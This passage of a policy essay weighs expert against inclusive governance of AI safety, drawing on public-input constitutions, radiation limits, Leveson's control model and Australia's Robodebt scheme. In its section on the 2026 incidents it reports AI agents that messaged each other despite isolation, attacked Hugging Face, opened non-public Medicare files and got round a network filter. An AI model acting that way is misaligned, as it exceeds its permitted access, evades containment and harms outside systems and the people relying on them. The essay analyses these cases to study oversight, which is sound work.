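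Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness between the models. The models' scores on a second scale differed by 22 points, just enough to be statistically significant, but the paper's table labels that scale "harmfulness" and its text labels it "harmlessness", so it is unclear which model the raters considered safer.

The bias results are the strongest evidence here that participation can improve a model. But the experiment compared one public constitution with one company constitution, so it can't separate the effect of asking the public from the effect of emphasising impartiality and disability. A specialist who added the same principles might have got the same improvement. Huang and colleagues also did not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution.

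The researchers made most of the important decisions themselves. They chose the population, the 21 opening statements, the rules for removing statements and the cut-off, which they set so that both constitutions would contain 95 ideas. Participants did not discuss the principles with one another or decide what the model should do when principles conflicted. The researchers did not ask them how much danger would justify withholding a model, so the study did not test whether the public could set a safety threshold.

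### OpenAI's survey and its sequel

OpenAI, whose Model Spec describes how its models should behave, tried a different method in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries read prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. Roughly a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

OpenAI had a language model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. This may overstate their agreement with the Model Spec, since the model had already been trained on human preference data. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

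Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. The company adopted some, postponed others, and rejected the rest on grounds of "principle or feasibility". This closely fits Arnstein's description of token participation, quoted by Cohen and Suzor, in which those in power keep the "right to judge the legitimacy or feasibility" of what citizens recommend. OpenAI also did not check the final proposals with the participants.

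According to LLMBase's news summary, *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It declined to allow the more tailored political content that participants wanted, citing the risk of large-scale political targeting, and postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI announced these as changes to the Model Spec and did not compare models trained before and after them.

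OpenAI's refusal to loosen its rule on political content, as the public wanted, is awkward for supporters of participation. OpenAI reasonably argued that participants judged one conversation at a time, and that a single tailored message looks harmless while millions of them might sway an election. However, the survey asked people which answers they preferred, so they mostly answered as users. They might have answered differently if asked how they would feel, as voters, about receiving such messages.

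The company also said that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy, especially platform rules, which users and developers can't override. Platform rules include the strictest limits on dangerous behaviour, so the public had the least influence over the rules most important for safety.

In January 2026, OpenAI published a follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), with about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 of the prompts, including many that participants wrote themselves. The full set preserves disagreements. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid religious commentary and another is to include relevant Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria for each prompt, but Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among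 participants.

In a test with 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, participants preferred the answer that scored higher on these criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The criteria capture some of what people want, but they don't reliably predict an individual's choice. Hitzig and colleagues offer them as a tool for studying disagreement and say that the criteria don't represent OpenAI's views. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI now lists collective alignment among its "public feedback mechanisms", which still places it on the consultation rung.

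In 2023, on OpenAI's behalf, the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 people to rank AI risks and priorities for governance. According to *Positive Alignment* (2026), participants worried about misuse and about relying on AI too much, and they wanted regulation. A ranking can show which risks people want addressed first, but not how much of any risk they would accept. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that major AI companies have explored democratic ways of governing alignment but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted them.

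### Radiation limits and delegated power

Radiation protection is a good test of the argument from values, because specialists have set its limits for decades. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body of experts, recommends that members of the public receive no more than 1 millisievert a year from regulated sources, excluding medical treatment. If cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, at about 5% per sievert, one year at this limit adds a lifetime cancer risk of roughly one in 20,000. The commission chose this limit without a citizens' assembly, and there is little public demand for one to reconsider it.

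Limits on radiation exposure show that measurement alone can't settle how much risk is acceptable. The United States allows radiation workers 50 millisieverts a year, while the European Union generally allows 20. Regulators in both places can read the same cancer studies, but they differ partly in how they weigh the workers' risk against the cost of reducing it, and in how willing they are to revise an old rule.

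Supporters of participation can reply that elected legislatures delegated this power. Congress created the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and can overrule it, and the commission normally has to publish proposed rules and consider public comments on them. In Europe, the member states' governments adopted the limits together. The people at risk therefore have some control, though it is indirect and most of them never use it.

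With this reply, the moral claim still holds but is less demanding. If voting for a legislature that appoints specialists is enough, the argument from values doesn't require patients on every board. On this view, expert governance is also more democratic than it first appears, as long as the experts work for an agency that voters can ultimately control.

Companies that set their own thresholds can't use the same defence. No legislature asked OpenAI to decide how much political persuasion is too much. A user in Nairobi can't vote for the American politicians with the most power over the company, and Kenya's parliament has much less influence on how the company trains its models. Customers can leave, but that doesn't protect them from messages other people generate. Delegation therefore supports a public regulator much better than it supports letting companies set their own thresholds.

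A citizens' assembly is a more direct alternative. Members of the public, usually chosen by lottery, hear evidence from different sides, discuss it for several days and make recommendations. Cohen and Suzor mention that Meta has tried such assemblies. Governments have used similar methods for decisions about serious technological risks. In 2017, 471 South Korean citizens considered whether the country should finish two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin Kori 5 and 6. After studying the arguments, 59.5% favoured finishing them, and the government resumed construction.

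Citizens answered the broad question of whether to accept the reactors, while specialists continued to set the dose limits. AI governance could divide the work similarly. An assembly might decide whether hospitals may use unverified translations when no interpreter is available, and leave the tests to engineers. But a representative national sample contains few people who live beside a reactor or speak a minority language, so the people who bear most of the risk may have little say.

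### When the majority is wrong

Another worry is that the public will simply make mistakes. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed how much depends on whether voters are usually right. Suppose 101 people vote independently between two options, one of which is correct, and each has the same probability *p* of choosing it. The chance that a majority gets it right is the sum, over every *k* from 51 to 101, of

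C(101, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(101 − *k*)

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of 101. If *p* is 0.6, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If *p* is 0.4, it is right only about 2% of the time. A specialist who is right 90% of the time would do worse than the first group and far better than the second.

The theorem therefore supports participation only on questions where ordinary people do better than chance. They plausibly do better than chance at judging whether a leaflet in their own language makes sense, but may not when a harm appears only at scale, as with tailored political messages. If they do worse than chance, asking more people makes a wrong majority answer more likely.

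Independence also matters, because voters who have all seen the same misleading news report can make the same mistake, just as similar reviewers can. Discussion can help people correct their mistakes, which raises *p*, but it can also lead them to copy a confident speaker. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how well the organisers run the discussion.

Condorcet also assumed that one option is correct. That assumption suits the question of how often the software fails, and perhaps how much harm a failure does, but not how many failures to accept in exchange for faster access. If people vote 98 to 3 on that last question, we learn what they want, but there may be no correct answer.

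### Contestation instead of consensus

Cohen and Suzor doubt that participation should aim at consensus. People have different interests, and apparent agreement may only mean that someone was absent or gave up. Companies can also keep contentious matters off the agenda, so participants may agree on a chatbot's tone without ever discussing whether to release it. Cohen and Suzor accept that inclusive discussion is useful, but they also want people outside the company to be able to challenge its decisions.

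A majority can miss a threat even to an interest it shares. Everyone wants to be able to use their own language, for example, but only Tigrinya speakers will notice the insecticides. In a vote on which faults to fix, they would probably lose to people annoyed by slow responses. If they can contest the decision, they have another way to be heard.

Cohen and Suzor name three conditions for people to challenge a company's decisions effectively. Affected people need to be able to organise, since individuals rarely have the time or technical knowledge to challenge a large company. Power over decisions must be divided, so that the company isn't the only judge of complaints against it. Challengers also need information from sources the company doesn't control. They add that not every decision should be equally open to challenge, which seems right, since a rule against helping to make nerve agents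 needs less room for dispute than one about political satire.

Beltoft and colleagues suggest recording disagreement in the constitutions of national AI models, with Denmark as their example. They would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A settled provision has no serious opposition, and an underdetermined one deliberately leaves a matter to be worked out later. A contested provision would have a main version and at least one minority version. For example, a health model's main rule might be to withhold any translation that nobody has checked, with a minority version that would show it with a warning. A hospital without interpreters could then use the minority rule if the people deploying the model allowed it.

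A provision would count as contested only if the dispute survived informed discussion, divided identifiable groups and concerned values rather than facts that evidence could settle. Keeping the losing versions also lets people see whether the same group loses every time. This is a good reason to record dissent, though the record might not give that group any power.

Beltoft and colleagues tested the process in a computer simulation and found that the constitution remained stable even when half the simulated citizens acted in bad faith. This result depends on people acting in good faith holding 75% of the seats on the decision-making committee. The researchers assumed that share, but a real government would have to find a way to achieve it.

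## Accountability: whether affected people can get failures corrected

Being able to challenge a decision achieves little if nobody has to respond. Suppose a Tigrinya-speaking patient complains that a leaflet told her to inject insecticide. If the complaint goes to an address that nobody checks, the clinic will keep printing the leaflet. According to the argument from control, preventing harm depends on failures being reported to someone with the power and the duty to correct them. The people harmed are often the first to know about a failure, so their ability to force a correction helps keep a system safe.

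### Safety as control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that accidents happen when nobody adequately controls how the parts of a system interact, which is possible even if every part works. Engineers had traditionally explained an accident as a chain of failures that starts when a part breaks or a person makes a mistake. Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) illustrates her explanation with a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. A protective system shut to keep liquid out of the flare, as its designers intended. This also trapped gas in the reactor, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded.

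In this theory, a controller is anything that keeps a system within safe limits, whether software, a person or an organisation. It needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a model of how the system works, and feedback about the system's state. A health service that uses translation software may want to avoid dangerously mistranslated leaflets and have the power to withdraw the software. It will still lose control if it wrongly believes the software works in Tigrinya and nobody tells it otherwise.

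Feedback can also be misleading. Leveson mentions accidents, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, in which the display showed operators the signal sent to a valve but not whether the valve had moved. Similarly, a count of leaflets printed shows that the software is running, but not that patients can safely follow the instructions.

Controllers form a hierarchy. In Leveson's diagram, legislatures are at the top, followed by regulators, courts, insurers, unions and user associations, then company managers, and finally the people and machines that run the process. Each level sets limits for the one below through laws, standards and budgets. Feedback travels upwards through incident reports, audits, whistleblowers and public hearings. An accident investigator therefore has to ask why the regulator didn't act as well as why a valve stuck. Leveson later added that managers in this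 loop need responsibility for safety, the authority to act, and accountability for what they do.

Leveson's account is a serious problem for the purely technical view because it makes governance part of safety engineering. Its support for inclusive governance is weaker. Leveson counts unions and user associations among the controllers, but she doesn't claim every safe system needs them. She also prefers government regulation to lawsuits by individuals, which she fears could stifle innovation.

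In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) goes further and argues that people exposed to hazards should have a voice in safeguarding AI systems. He discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly based on an automated risk classification. Dobbe argues that the system lacked any model of what a false accusation does to a family. If its designers had included one, they would have seen that people needed a proper way to dispute the result. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) combines Leveson's model with participatory mapping, which suggests that other people can help engineers draw the diagram.

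One limitation, as *From Silos to Systems* (2024) points out, is that engineers developed the method for technologies where people agree about what is unsafe. Everyone wants an aeroplane to stay in the air, but a minister may consider a harsh fraud detector a success. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the method to loss of control over AI, but leaves open whether it would work for artificial general intelligence.

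### From a harm to a correction

Correcting a harm takes several steps, and any of them can fail. First, somebody has to recognise the harm. The patient with the leaflet may assume that she misread it, and if she follows the instructions, she may die before she can complain.

The patient or someone else then has to report the failure. Patients need a complaint channel in their own language. Workers can also report problems, and a nurse who sees 30 leaflets a day may spot a pattern that no single patient could. If her manager tells her to keep quiet, she can go to a regulator or a newspaper as a whistleblower.

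An investigator must find out whether the leaflet was a single mistake or one of thousands. Auditors can help by checking a random sample of leaflets, without waiting for a complaint. Somebody with authority then has to decide what to do, and somebody has to make the correction and check that it worked.

Organisations often correct an individual case without fixing what caused it. A clinic may apologise, give the patient a correct leaflet and close the complaint, while its software keeps making the same error for other patients.

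Improving one step may achieve little if another step usually fails. Suppose a correction depends on five steps, each of which works 90% of the time, independently of the others. About 59% of harms would then be corrected. If managers acted on only 10% of the findings that reached them, that share would fall to 6.6%, and perfect reporting would raise it only to 7.3%.

The Texas City oil refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005, had this type of problem. According to Leveson, company audits had identified serious risks, but managers didn't intervene, and they discouraged staff from reporting safety problems upwards.

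### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed at several of these steps for more than four years. It used simple arithmetic and no machine learning, so it is evidence about automated decisions in general, not advanced AI.

The scheme looked for people who had been overpaid benefits because they had under-reported their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the software spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year's fortnights, then compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the Department of Human Services asked the person to prove that the reported earnings were right. Anyone who couldn't received a demand for repayment.

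Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would calculate that she had left A$1,000 unreported in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, although she had reported everything correctly. She might need old payslips to prove this, since the scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year.

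In Leveson's terms, the controller's model was wrong because it assumed people earn the same amount every fortnight. Its feedback was also misleading, because when someone paid a false debt out of fear or confusion, the department could count the money as a recovered overpayment.

The department raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that it recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Another New Daily report links the scheme to the suicides of several people the government was pursuing for false debts.

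The government expected the scheme to save A$4.7 billion, but AAP reports that the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. A class action led to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020, most of which was refunds and cancelled debts.

In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The proposal that a cabinet committee approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging or the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the proposal.

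By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism. A former senior official told the later inquiry that a sharp rise in complaints led the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, to open an investigation (InDaily, *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a 'red flag' for watchdog*, 2023). But according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported flaws in the scheme but accepted that it was operating lawfully, and ministers used the report to defend it.

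Some people appealed and won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The department didn't appeal the ruling or change the scheme, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. The manager of the department's appeals branch later admitted to the inquiry that she hadn't read a key decision. According to The New Daily, she said the tribunal made 13,000 decisions a year and nobody could read them all.

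Frontline staff had doubts too. The Canberra Times reported a union survey in which 85% of staff said the department wasn't prepared for the scheme's effect on vulnerable people. *Government response Robodebt Royal Commission Report*, by the union, the CPSU, claims that managers ignored, silenced and even threatened members who spoke out. The union has an interest in saying so, but the Australian Public Service Commission's later findings are consistent with its claim. The Commission found that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct 97 times, and SBS reports that the breaches included creating a culture that prevented people from properly raising problems.

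The scheme ended only after people with debts went to court. Victoria Legal Aid helped Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, bring a test case, and the government cancelled her debt before the court could rule. Deanna Amato then brought a second case. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful, and in November the Federal Court, with the government's consent, declared Amato's debt invalid.

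A royal commission, Australia's most powerful type of public inquiry, heard 115 witnesses and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). The commissioner was dismayed by officials' dishonesty and equally disheartened that the Ombudsman, the tribunal and two other oversight offices had not hindered the scheme, according to a summary released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

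### What would have stopped Robodebt sooner

The dates below are estimates of when each safeguard could first have stopped the scheme if officials had respected it.

| Safeguard | Earliest likely date | Role of affected people |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet sees the 2014 legal advice | March 2015, before launch | None |
| Staff check a sample of debts against payslips | The 2015 pilot | Supplying records |
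| The department acts on Carney's ruling | March 2017 | Bringing the appeal |
| The Ombudsman gets honest answers | April 2017 | Complaining |
| A court hears a test case | When someone can afford to bring one | Bringing the case |

The best safeguard was for officials to disclose the legal advice, which needed no participation from affected people. If Withnell and his colleagues had told the cabinet committee about the advice, the government would probably have had to change the law or drop the proposal, and nobody would have received a false debt. An honest answer to the Ombudsman could have spared people about 31 of the scheme's 52 months. This supports expert governance, because lawyers and investigators already had the relevant skills.

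But officials had disabled the expert safeguards by withholding information. After that, the court cases mattered because the department had to answer them. Tribunal appeals gave people less power, since the department could accept each loss and carry on. A right of appeal is therefore only part of a core layer for this hazard. Somebody must also have a duty to look for patterns in the appeals and change the system.

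The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations that combine both approaches. It called for a body to audit automated decisions, a legal duty for departments to assist the Ombudsman, and publication of the tribunal's first-level decisions on important questions. It also recommended consultation with advocacy groups and frontline staff, and a clear way to seek review of automated decisions. None of the recommendations would give people on benefits a vote on a new scheme, so they mostly reach the consultation rung of Arnstein's ladder.

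The commissioner doubted that rules would be enough. She wrote in her preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that preventing a repeat would depend on whether those in power wanted to, "because culture is set from the top down".

### The OpenAI incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

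The attack lasted three days, too short a time for any complaint procedure to have stopped it. Containment might have stopped it, for example by running the agents on machines with no internet access. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes redesigning a system to eliminate a hazard as the gold standard in Leveson's approach, and the hazard here was the agents' access to the internet. Outsiders did supply important feedback, since Hugging Face, the victim, announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were behind it. Hugging Face could do this because it had technical staff and could read its own logs.

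The second incident began earlier, in June, when an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal, part of the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. That was 72 to 101 days after the access and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI learned of it, depending on the exact dates in June and August.

Faster reporting could have shortened only the second part of the delay. During that time, unless the Australian government had noticed the access itself, it couldn't examine the files, close the gap or warn anyone whose information might have been exposed. The files weren't necessarily patient records, so the direct harm may have been small. But someone else could have used the same gap in the meantime.

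The first part of the delay may have done more harm. If OpenAI had noticed in June that an agent was opening files on an outside system, it would have had a reason to check its other tests before the attack on Hugging Face in July. The check might not have prevented the attack, because the two incidents may have had different causes. The obvious remedy was better monitoring inside OpenAI, and patients could not have helped with that because they had no way to see what the agent was doing.

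Accountability can still prevent later incidents by making earlier ones known. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. If Anthropic had detected and shared this in the spring, other companies could have checked their own tests then. An industry-wide reporting system would make such warnings routine, as aviation's does.

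Later events suggest that OpenAI's corrections after July were incomplete. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. This was a much stronger correction, but the company itself decides when those safeguards are good enough.

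### Audits, reports and evaluators

Audit laws such as Illinois's require an outsider to review a company's safety work even when nobody has complained. At Texas City, auditors found the risks, but their findings didn't oblige anyone to act. An audit law is therefore more useful if a regulator reads the results and can order changes. Publishing the results also helps, because outsiders can then ask why a company hasn't fixed a known fault.

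Incident reporting rules limit how long a company can wait before disclosing a failure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But it defines such incidents mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so an agent opening files on a Medicare portal would probably not count. The reports also go to a Californian state office, which has no duty to Australian patients. A better rule would cover any unauthorised access and require the company to tell the system's owner promptly. With a three-day limit, Australia would have heard between 7 and 37 days sooner.

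Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work inside a company with access to its systems. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for them in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to having them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) treats an outside request as a control action and the company's response as feedback. An embedded evaluator could shorten that exchange from months to hours, which might have helped with the Medicare files.

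The evaluators' power depends on the terms of their appointment. If they can only advise, they are in much the same position as the auditors at Texas City. If the company chooses them and can dismiss them, they may also hesitate to embarrass it. The power of the external auditors in the voluntary White House accord depends on the same terms. A regulator could appoint the evaluators and receive their reports directly, which would also be expert governance.

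### Giving workers power

Workers are harder to mislead than outside auditors, because many of them built the system or use it every day. Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, argues that protecting whistleblowers isn't enough to make use of their knowledge, because companies can offset the protection with generous departure packages and non-disclosure agreements. She also thinks outside regulators will struggle, since the technology keeps changing and insiders know much more about it and learn it much sooner.

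She proposes giving each company two chambers, one representing the shareholders and one representing the workers. Together they would elect the top managers, and the workers' chamber could veto major strategic decisions. This would give workers more power than German workers have. In large German companies, employees elect half of the supervisory board, but the shareholders choose the chair, who has the deciding vote.

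Evidence from manufacturing gives some support to the idea that giving affected people a say in safety can reduce harm. *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (Reilly, Paci and Holl, 1995) compared British plants. Those with joint safety committees whose worker members were all chosen by unions had 5.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 employees than those where management alone made safety decisions. This comparison can't prove that the committees prevented injuries, because careful companies may also be more willing to have them.

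Alison Morantz's *Coal Mine Safety* (2013) compared unionised and non-unionised underground coal mines in the United States between 1993 and 2010. The unionised mines had substantially fewer deaths and serious injuries but more reported injuries overall. Morantz suggests that the two kinds of mine reported injuries differently. If miners with a union felt safer reporting minor accidents, managers would have had more warnings to act on. A rise in reports after a company gives workers more power could then be a good sign.

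However, miners know about the danger and could be killed by it, whereas engineers at an AI company know about the risk but most of it falls on others, such as Hugging Face or a patient in Australia. Many engineers also own shares in their employer, so their financial interests may be closer to the investors' than to the public's. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. A workers' chamber would presumably have sided with him. The letter doesn't show that the employees were wrong or careless about safety, but workers won't always side with the people who want to restrain management.

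The mining evidence applies better to workers who use AI systems on the public. A nurse handing out leaflets or a benefits officer explaining a false debt sees the harm directly and usually gains nothing from hiding it. A safety committee in the clinic might therefore do more for Tigrinya speakers than one at the company that made the software.

### Accountability without inclusion

Supporters of expert governance can argue that a competent regulator with independent auditors could provide the safeguards these cases needed without giving affected people any formal role. Robodebt needed officials who told the truth, an Ombudsman able to obtain documents, and lawyers whom ministers could not ignore. The National Anti-Corruption Commission made no recommendations because it thought the improvements the government had already made to its budget process and its dealings with the Ombudsman should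 prevent similar corruption. The OpenAI incidents needed better containment and monitoring.

A fair comparison of regulators with complaint channels and patient panels has to assume that both work reasonably well or that both often fail. At Moerdijk, Leveson recounts, Dutch inspectors with limited resources mainly checked that Shell had the right documents and overlooked its departures from its own safety system. But complaint channels and patient panels can also be underfunded and ignored, so it isn't enough to reply that real regulators often fall short.

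Two routes to a correction are better than one when each often fails. Suppose a regulator has a 30% chance each year of stopping a harmful system. Stopping it would then take about 3.3 years on average. Suppose affected people can also go to court, with a 20% chance of success each year. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%, and the average wait falls to about 2.3 years. Stopping a scheme like Robodebt one year earlier could prevent tens of thousands of false debts.

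The benefit depends on that independence. If a department hides the same legal advice from both the Ombudsman and the court, both routes may fail. But a person who has received a false debt already knows what she earned, so officials can't hide it from her. She also has a reason to persist after the regulator closes its file, as Masterton and Amato did.

Affected people help most in getting failures corrected when they can see and prove the harm and an institution has reasons not to look for it. To do this, they need rights that others can't ignore, such as a right to be given reasons for a decision, a pause in debt collection during a dispute, and funding for test cases. These rights are forms of inclusive governance, but they don't require seats on the body that designs the system. A competent regulator could also create and enforce them, so inclusive governance and regulation work well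 together.

Affected people can do little to get a failure corrected when they can't see the harm, as with the Medicare files, or when it happens too fast for anyone to complain. They can't help correct a catastrophe that nobody survives. Leveson warned in 2004 that as accidents become more destructive, engineers can rely less on learning from them and must put more effort into preventing the first one. For loss of control over AI, that means learning from near misses such as the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the people who can work out why those agents escaped are specialists, but the companies that employ them shouldn't be the only ones with access to the evidence.

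## Whether wider decision-making makes safety slower or weaker

Giving more people a say over AI takes time and can give more people the power to block decisions. An agent that has escaped its sandbox could do harm before a committee can meet. So one can accept that outsiders spot dangerous mistranslations and help to correct false debts, yet still believe that including them would make the worst risks harder to control.

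*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on preventing human extinction, argues that a committee from several institutions can be expected to take fewer risks than any one of them, because its members pool their knowledge and all want to survive. But it warns that collaborative governance, in which governments, companies or other groups exchange reliable information and commitments, is "not guaranteed to be safer or more effective". Institutions that depend on one another may fail together, or cause errors by interfering with one another. They may collude against the public or slip into groupthink. Each may also leave a well-known danger for the others to deal with.

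Three AI companies could have all these problems without including any patients, so the warning isn't specific to inclusion. But a more inclusive body usually has more members to coordinate, which probably makes most of the problems worse.

### The cost of waiting

The United Nations is the obvious example of a broad, slow body. Its member states agreed in September 2024 to create a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, settled its terms in August 2025 and launched it a month later, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* (2025). The first full meeting opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, more than 21 months after the agreement. OpenAI's agents began their three-day attack on Hugging Face five days after the meeting opened.

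The Security Council discussed such risks on 23 September, 72 days after the attack ended. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), this was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

*New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (United Nations in Ukraine, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres admitted in Geneva that AI was moving faster than the world's institutions could respond. The UN is unlikely to catch up soon. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, who expects no material change in the short run. Member states cannot review the powers of the Global Dialogue and the UN's scientific panel until 2027 or 2028.

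No national parliament would have stopped a three-day attack, so it would be unfair to blame an annual discussion for failing to do so. Slowness is a more serious problem when a broad body has to write the rules.

Delay does the most harm when rules soon go out of date. Suppose a few specialists can write a rule today that prevents 60% of the harm from some type of AI system, while a wider body would need an extra year to write one that prevents 90%. If the harm occurs at a steady rate, the wider body's rule prevents more of it only if the rules stay useful for more than three years from today. If new systems make both rules obsolete after two years, the specialists' rule prevents 14.4 months' worth of harm and the wider body's prevents 10.8. These numbers are invented, and the example depends on the wider body writing the better rule. If its rule is no better, waiting for it only allows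 more harm.

### Voices and vetoes

A decision-making process can include people without giving each of them a veto. They can give evidence, object and perhaps demand a reply without being able to prevent the decision. A chair can limit the delay this causes by setting a deadline for comments, whereas a veto can delay a rule indefinitely.

The effect of vetoes on safety depends on what they block. Suppose each party independently approves a good safety rule with probability 0.95. If the rule needs everyone's approval, it passes with probability 0.95^*n* for *n* parties, which is 60% for ten parties and 21% for thirty. Now suppose a model can be released only if every reviewer approves, and each reviewer independently clears a dangerous model by mistake with probability 0.3. Three reviewers would all clear it only 2.7% of the time. The last column of the table assumes each reviewer clears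 a safe model with probability 0.9.

| Parties who must all agree | A good safety rule passes | A dangerous release goes ahead | A safe release goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 30% | 90% |
| 3 | 86% | 2.7% | 73% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.0006% | 35% |
| 30 | 21% | Practically never | 4% |

Extra vetoes can weaken or strengthen safety, depending on what happens when people fail to agree. Vetoing a rule leaves the public exposed if companies may release whatever no rule forbids, but where companies need permission first, as they do for medicines, a veto on a release keeps a dangerous product off the market. People who fear vetoes are usually thinking of vetoes on rules, while people who want more reviewers are usually thinking of releases, so both may be right.

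The results also depend on the assumption of independence, and relaxing it can help or harm safety. If thirty countries vote as five solid blocs, a good rule's chance of passing rises from 21% to 77%. But if three reviewers share a blind spot, the chance that a dangerous release goes ahead could rise from 2.7% towards 30%.

A broad body can also adopt rules by majority vote, so that no single member can veto them. If thirty parties need only a two-thirds majority, the rule in the example is practically certain to pass. But sovereign states can refuse to join an agreement that lets others outvote them, so international bodies often rely on consensus.

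Powers to stop something are easier to share. *ARCHES* suggests letting each member of a diverse governance committee start a safe shutdown of an AI system. In aviation, countries already share a similar power, since each can ground an aircraft model. On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, the second crash of that model in under five months. China's regulator grounded the model on 11 March, the European Union's on 12 March, and the American regulator, which had certified the aircraft and knew it best, on 13 March. No regulator needed another's consent, so spreading the power among many countries made the response faster. But the regulators were all specialist agencies, so the case supports including more countries rather than passengers.

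Blocking a model can also do harm. With ten reviewers who can each stop a release, only 35% of safe models get through, and some of the blocked ones might have helped patients. Requiring two objections instead of one raises that share to 74%, while a dangerous model still gets through only about once in 7,000 attempts. Stopping a system that people already rely on can also be dangerous. *ARCHES* compares this to a hospital where one doctor can safely take a sick day but not all the doctors can at once.

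### Findings that are dangerous to share

A laboratory that discovers how to get instructions for a pathogen out of a model can't put them on a public agenda. If each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it each year, ten people have a 90% chance of keeping it for a year, but a hundred have only a 37% chance. A body that represents every country would need far more than ten people.

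*ARCHES* recommends keeping some tests for very dangerous systems secret from the designers and using them only for the final decision. If developers know every safety test in advance, they may build systems that pass the tests without being safe, even if they don't mean to cheat. This favours an outside body, because the tests have to be secret from the company.

Most people involved in a decision don't need the dangerous details. To judge whether a company should release the model, they need to know that testers extracted usable instructions, how often this happened and whether the company has fixed the fault, but they don't need the instructions themselves. Some cases, such as mistranslated leaflets, involve hardly any secrets.

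Secrecy can also keep a warning from someone who needs it, as when the Australian government waited to hear about the agent that had opened files on its Medicare portal. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Security Council in September that governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts should have secure channels for sharing new vulnerabilities. Those channels would have covered the Medicare portal, but it is less clear whether a small clinic would count as critical infrastructure.

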